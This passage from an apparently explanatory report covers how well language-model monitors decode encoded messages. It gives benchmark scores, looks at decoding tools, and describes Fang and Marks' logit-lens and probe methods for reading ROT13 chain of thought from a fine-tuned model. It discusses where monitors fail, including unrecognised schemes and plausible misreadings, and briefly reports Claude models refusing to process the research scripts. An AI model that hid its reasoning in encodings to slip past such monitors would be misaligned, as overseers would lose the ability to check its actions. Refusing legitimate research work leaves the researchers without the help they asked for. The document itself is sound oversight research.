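| Undoing one encoding | 85 | 16.5 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Two operations | 156 | 2.6 | 69.2 | 69.9 |
| Three or more operations | 21 | 0.0 | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| Following the script's own logic | 1,230 | 1.5 | 46.1 | 35.4 |

If GPT-5.6 Terra gets a single operation right 82% to 91% of the time, and errors are independent, it should get two in a row right 68% to 83% of the time and three in a row 56% to 75%. Its score is within the expected range for two operations but far below it for three or more. Keeping track of several operations seems to be hard in itself, though 21 items are too few for a precise estimate.

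The benchmark can't show whether the models did better on common encodings. Only seven items needed a single step of ordinary Base64 decoding, and each of Google's and OpenAI's models found five of them.

GPT-5.6 Terra had the best overall result, but 31% of the items it reported were wrong. When Qwen3-8B, a weaker model, could not recover an address, it often copied one of the example addresses from its instructions, an error that a simple filter can remove. The stronger models more often gave an address close to the real one, or one that looked genuine but had no source in the script. Kim and colleagues warn that such errors are more plausible and may take analysts more effort to check, even if a better model makes fewer of them.

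The researchers also tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but left them out because the models refused to process the scripts. Some Claude models had also refused Base64 tasks in an earlier benchmark. A monitor built on a model that refuses suspicious text would be unable to read the messages that most need checking, though the refusals would be visible.

#### With and without decoding tools

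Kim and colleagues then gave Qwen3-8B tools for Base64, shift ciphers and other common operations, and told it to use them instead of guessing. Its score on items in plain view rose from 67% to 73%, and it copied far fewer examples from its instructions. Its score fell on items that needed one or more standard operations, even though the tools could perform them. Its score on items that depended on the script's own logic stayed between 1% and 3%.

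The researchers attribute part of the fall to the extra steps, which left more answers incomplete or unreadable. The comparison was also uneven, because the version with tools was limited to 4,096 tokens per response instead of 8,192 to leave room for the record of its tool calls. The model had not been trained to use these particular tools. The result shows that access to a decoder doesn't guarantee better decoding, but it comes from one small model and is weak evidence of how a leading model would perform with the same tools.

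### Do tools make a monitor's own skill irrelevant?

For known schemes, evidence about unaided decoding matters little for oversight, because a monitor can hand every message to a program. A short program decodes rot-8 and Base64 without errors, while models still make mistakes. The monitor may not need to recognise the scheme, since the program can run every decoder on its list and report any result that reads as English.

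But something must first recognise that the text is encoded and choose a decoder. If a model does this, it may also do worse on less familiar encodings. A model that mistakes a rare encoding for noise is unlikely to call a decoder, and one that mistakes Atbash for ROT13 will call the wrong one. Running every decoder on every message avoids these errors only for encodings that have a decoder, and it produces false matches that someone has to sort out.

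There is little direct evidence on how well models make this choice. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* is optimistic, as its title indicates. Its decoding tasks range from ROT13, which it classes as easy, through other shifts to substitution ciphers the model has never seen. But its example questions name the cipher and any shift, so an agent only has to decide whether it can decode the text unaided. A monitor would first have to work out what kind of text it has.

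The objection therefore holds for decoding, but only partly for noticing that a message is encoded and identifying the scheme. Anyone who relies on a monitor with tools should test the whole system on unlabelled messages, including some in rare schemes and some that are not encoded. The test should count wrong readings separately from reported failures, because both lower an overall accuracy score equally.

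### Reading encoded reasoning from inside the model

Monitors also read an agent's chain of thought, which helps only if the text is legible and reflects what the model is doing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than the previous model's, though OpenAI had seen no evidence of reasoning concealed in ordinary text.

Encoded reasoning is a chain of thought written in a cipher or encoding instead of plain language. If nobody could identify the scheme, neither a program nor a second model could decode it reliably. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) tests a way to recover the meaning from the model's internal activity without knowing the cipher.

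To measure how well their method worked, the researchers needed encoded reasoning whose true content they knew. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model to write its chain of thought in ROT13 and its final answer in English. A program could decode the ROT13 exactly, so the researchers could compare the decoded text with what their method recovered.

The model answered 50 questions that each take two steps of reasoning, such as which city is the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To answer, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. It got 72% of the final answers right. Its ROT13 reasoning named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for its frequent spelling mistakes. The model was therefore doing some useful reasoning in ROT13, not just producing text that looked like reasoning.

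#### The logit lens

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 80 in this model. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents the text so far. After the last layer, the model converts the activations into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then into the probability that each token comes next. The logit lens applies this final conversion to the activations of an earlier layer:

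pₗ = softmax(W · norm(hₗ))

Here hₗ stands for the activations after layer l, norm is a rescaling step, W is the table that converts activations into scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result lists the tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

Fang and Marks applied the lens to every layer as the model wrote its ROT13 reasoning. For each encoded word, they measured the probability that the lens gave to the English translation. This probability peaked around layer 58, in the later part of the model. The model seems to represent the word in English first and convert it to ROT13 in the last layers. Fang and Marks compare this to earlier findings that the middle layers of multilingual models represent several languages in terms of the dominant one.

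#### From fragments to a readable text

The lens produces a string of words and fragments. With the best settings, one transcript begins "so figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". To turn such strings into prose, Fang and Marks removed repeated words, gave the rest to a small Llama model, and told it to reconstruct a corrupted transcript. A larger Llama model then graded how similar the reconstruction was to the true reasoning, from 0 (every sentence is about something different) to 10 (the content is effectively the same).

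The researchers added two baselines to compare the grades against. In the first, the grader compared the transcripts of two questions picked at random. This is a demanding baseline because all 50 questions have the same form, and much of the wording is the same whichever person and state they involve. In the second, the grader received the raw ROT13 text, which shows how much credit it would give without any translation.

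Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40, where the lens gave mostly unrelated fragments. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 made little difference. The best results came from using layer 58 and keeping only the tokens that the lens scored highly, which removed much of the noise from the small model's input.

The reconstructions could still be fluent and wrong. In one case, the true reasoning was that Hillary Clinton was the US Secretary of State in 2009, under Barack Obama. The lens output included both names, but it also included the fragment "Cond" several times. The small model completed this as Condoleezza Rice, Clinton's predecessor, and changed the president to George W. Bush to match. Its reconstruction later returned to Clinton and ended with the correct capital, Springfield. In another case, the reconstruction gave Sally Ride's birthplace as Sacramento,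 but the true reasoning included only the state, California.

These errors resemble GPT-4's misreadings of rare shifts, since a model again filled gaps in weak evidence with likely text. The re-encoding check can't catch them, because the method is meant for unidentified schemes and produces a paraphrase, not an exact plaintext. Comparing the paraphrase with the fragments would have exposed the change of president here, because the fragments included "Barack Obama". One wrong name may barely change a grade for the whole text, even if the name is what a monitor needs to know.

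Fang and Marks also tried a more targeted method, an activation probe. They recorded the model's activations for a name such as "Sally Ride" and then looked for similar activations while the model reasoned in ROT13. The similarity rose where the encoded text was about that person, most clearly around layer 20. A probe can find only what its user looks for, but it avoids the paraphrasing step and its errors.

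#### How far the result extends

ROT13 is the most common shift online and replaces English letter for letter. The fine-tuning was light, so the model may have kept most of its original way of representing English and learned little more than how to convert it to ROT13 at the end. Fang and Marks point out both limits, and they expect that encoded reasoning that arose on its own would more probably come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Such reasoning could be more complex and correspond less closely to English, so the logit lens might recover few English words from it.

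The method also relied on some prior knowledge. The researchers chose layer 58 because its output best matched the true translations, which they had only because they knew the cipher. With an unknown cipher, they would need another way to choose a layer, perhaps by looking for the most coherent English. That may work, since a reader can easily see the difference between layers 40 and 58, but the experiment did not test it.

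The lens and the probe need access to the model's activations. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone can get it for a model with published weights. A company that uses a commercial model over the internet usually receives only text, so it would have to rely on the developer for this kind of monitoring.
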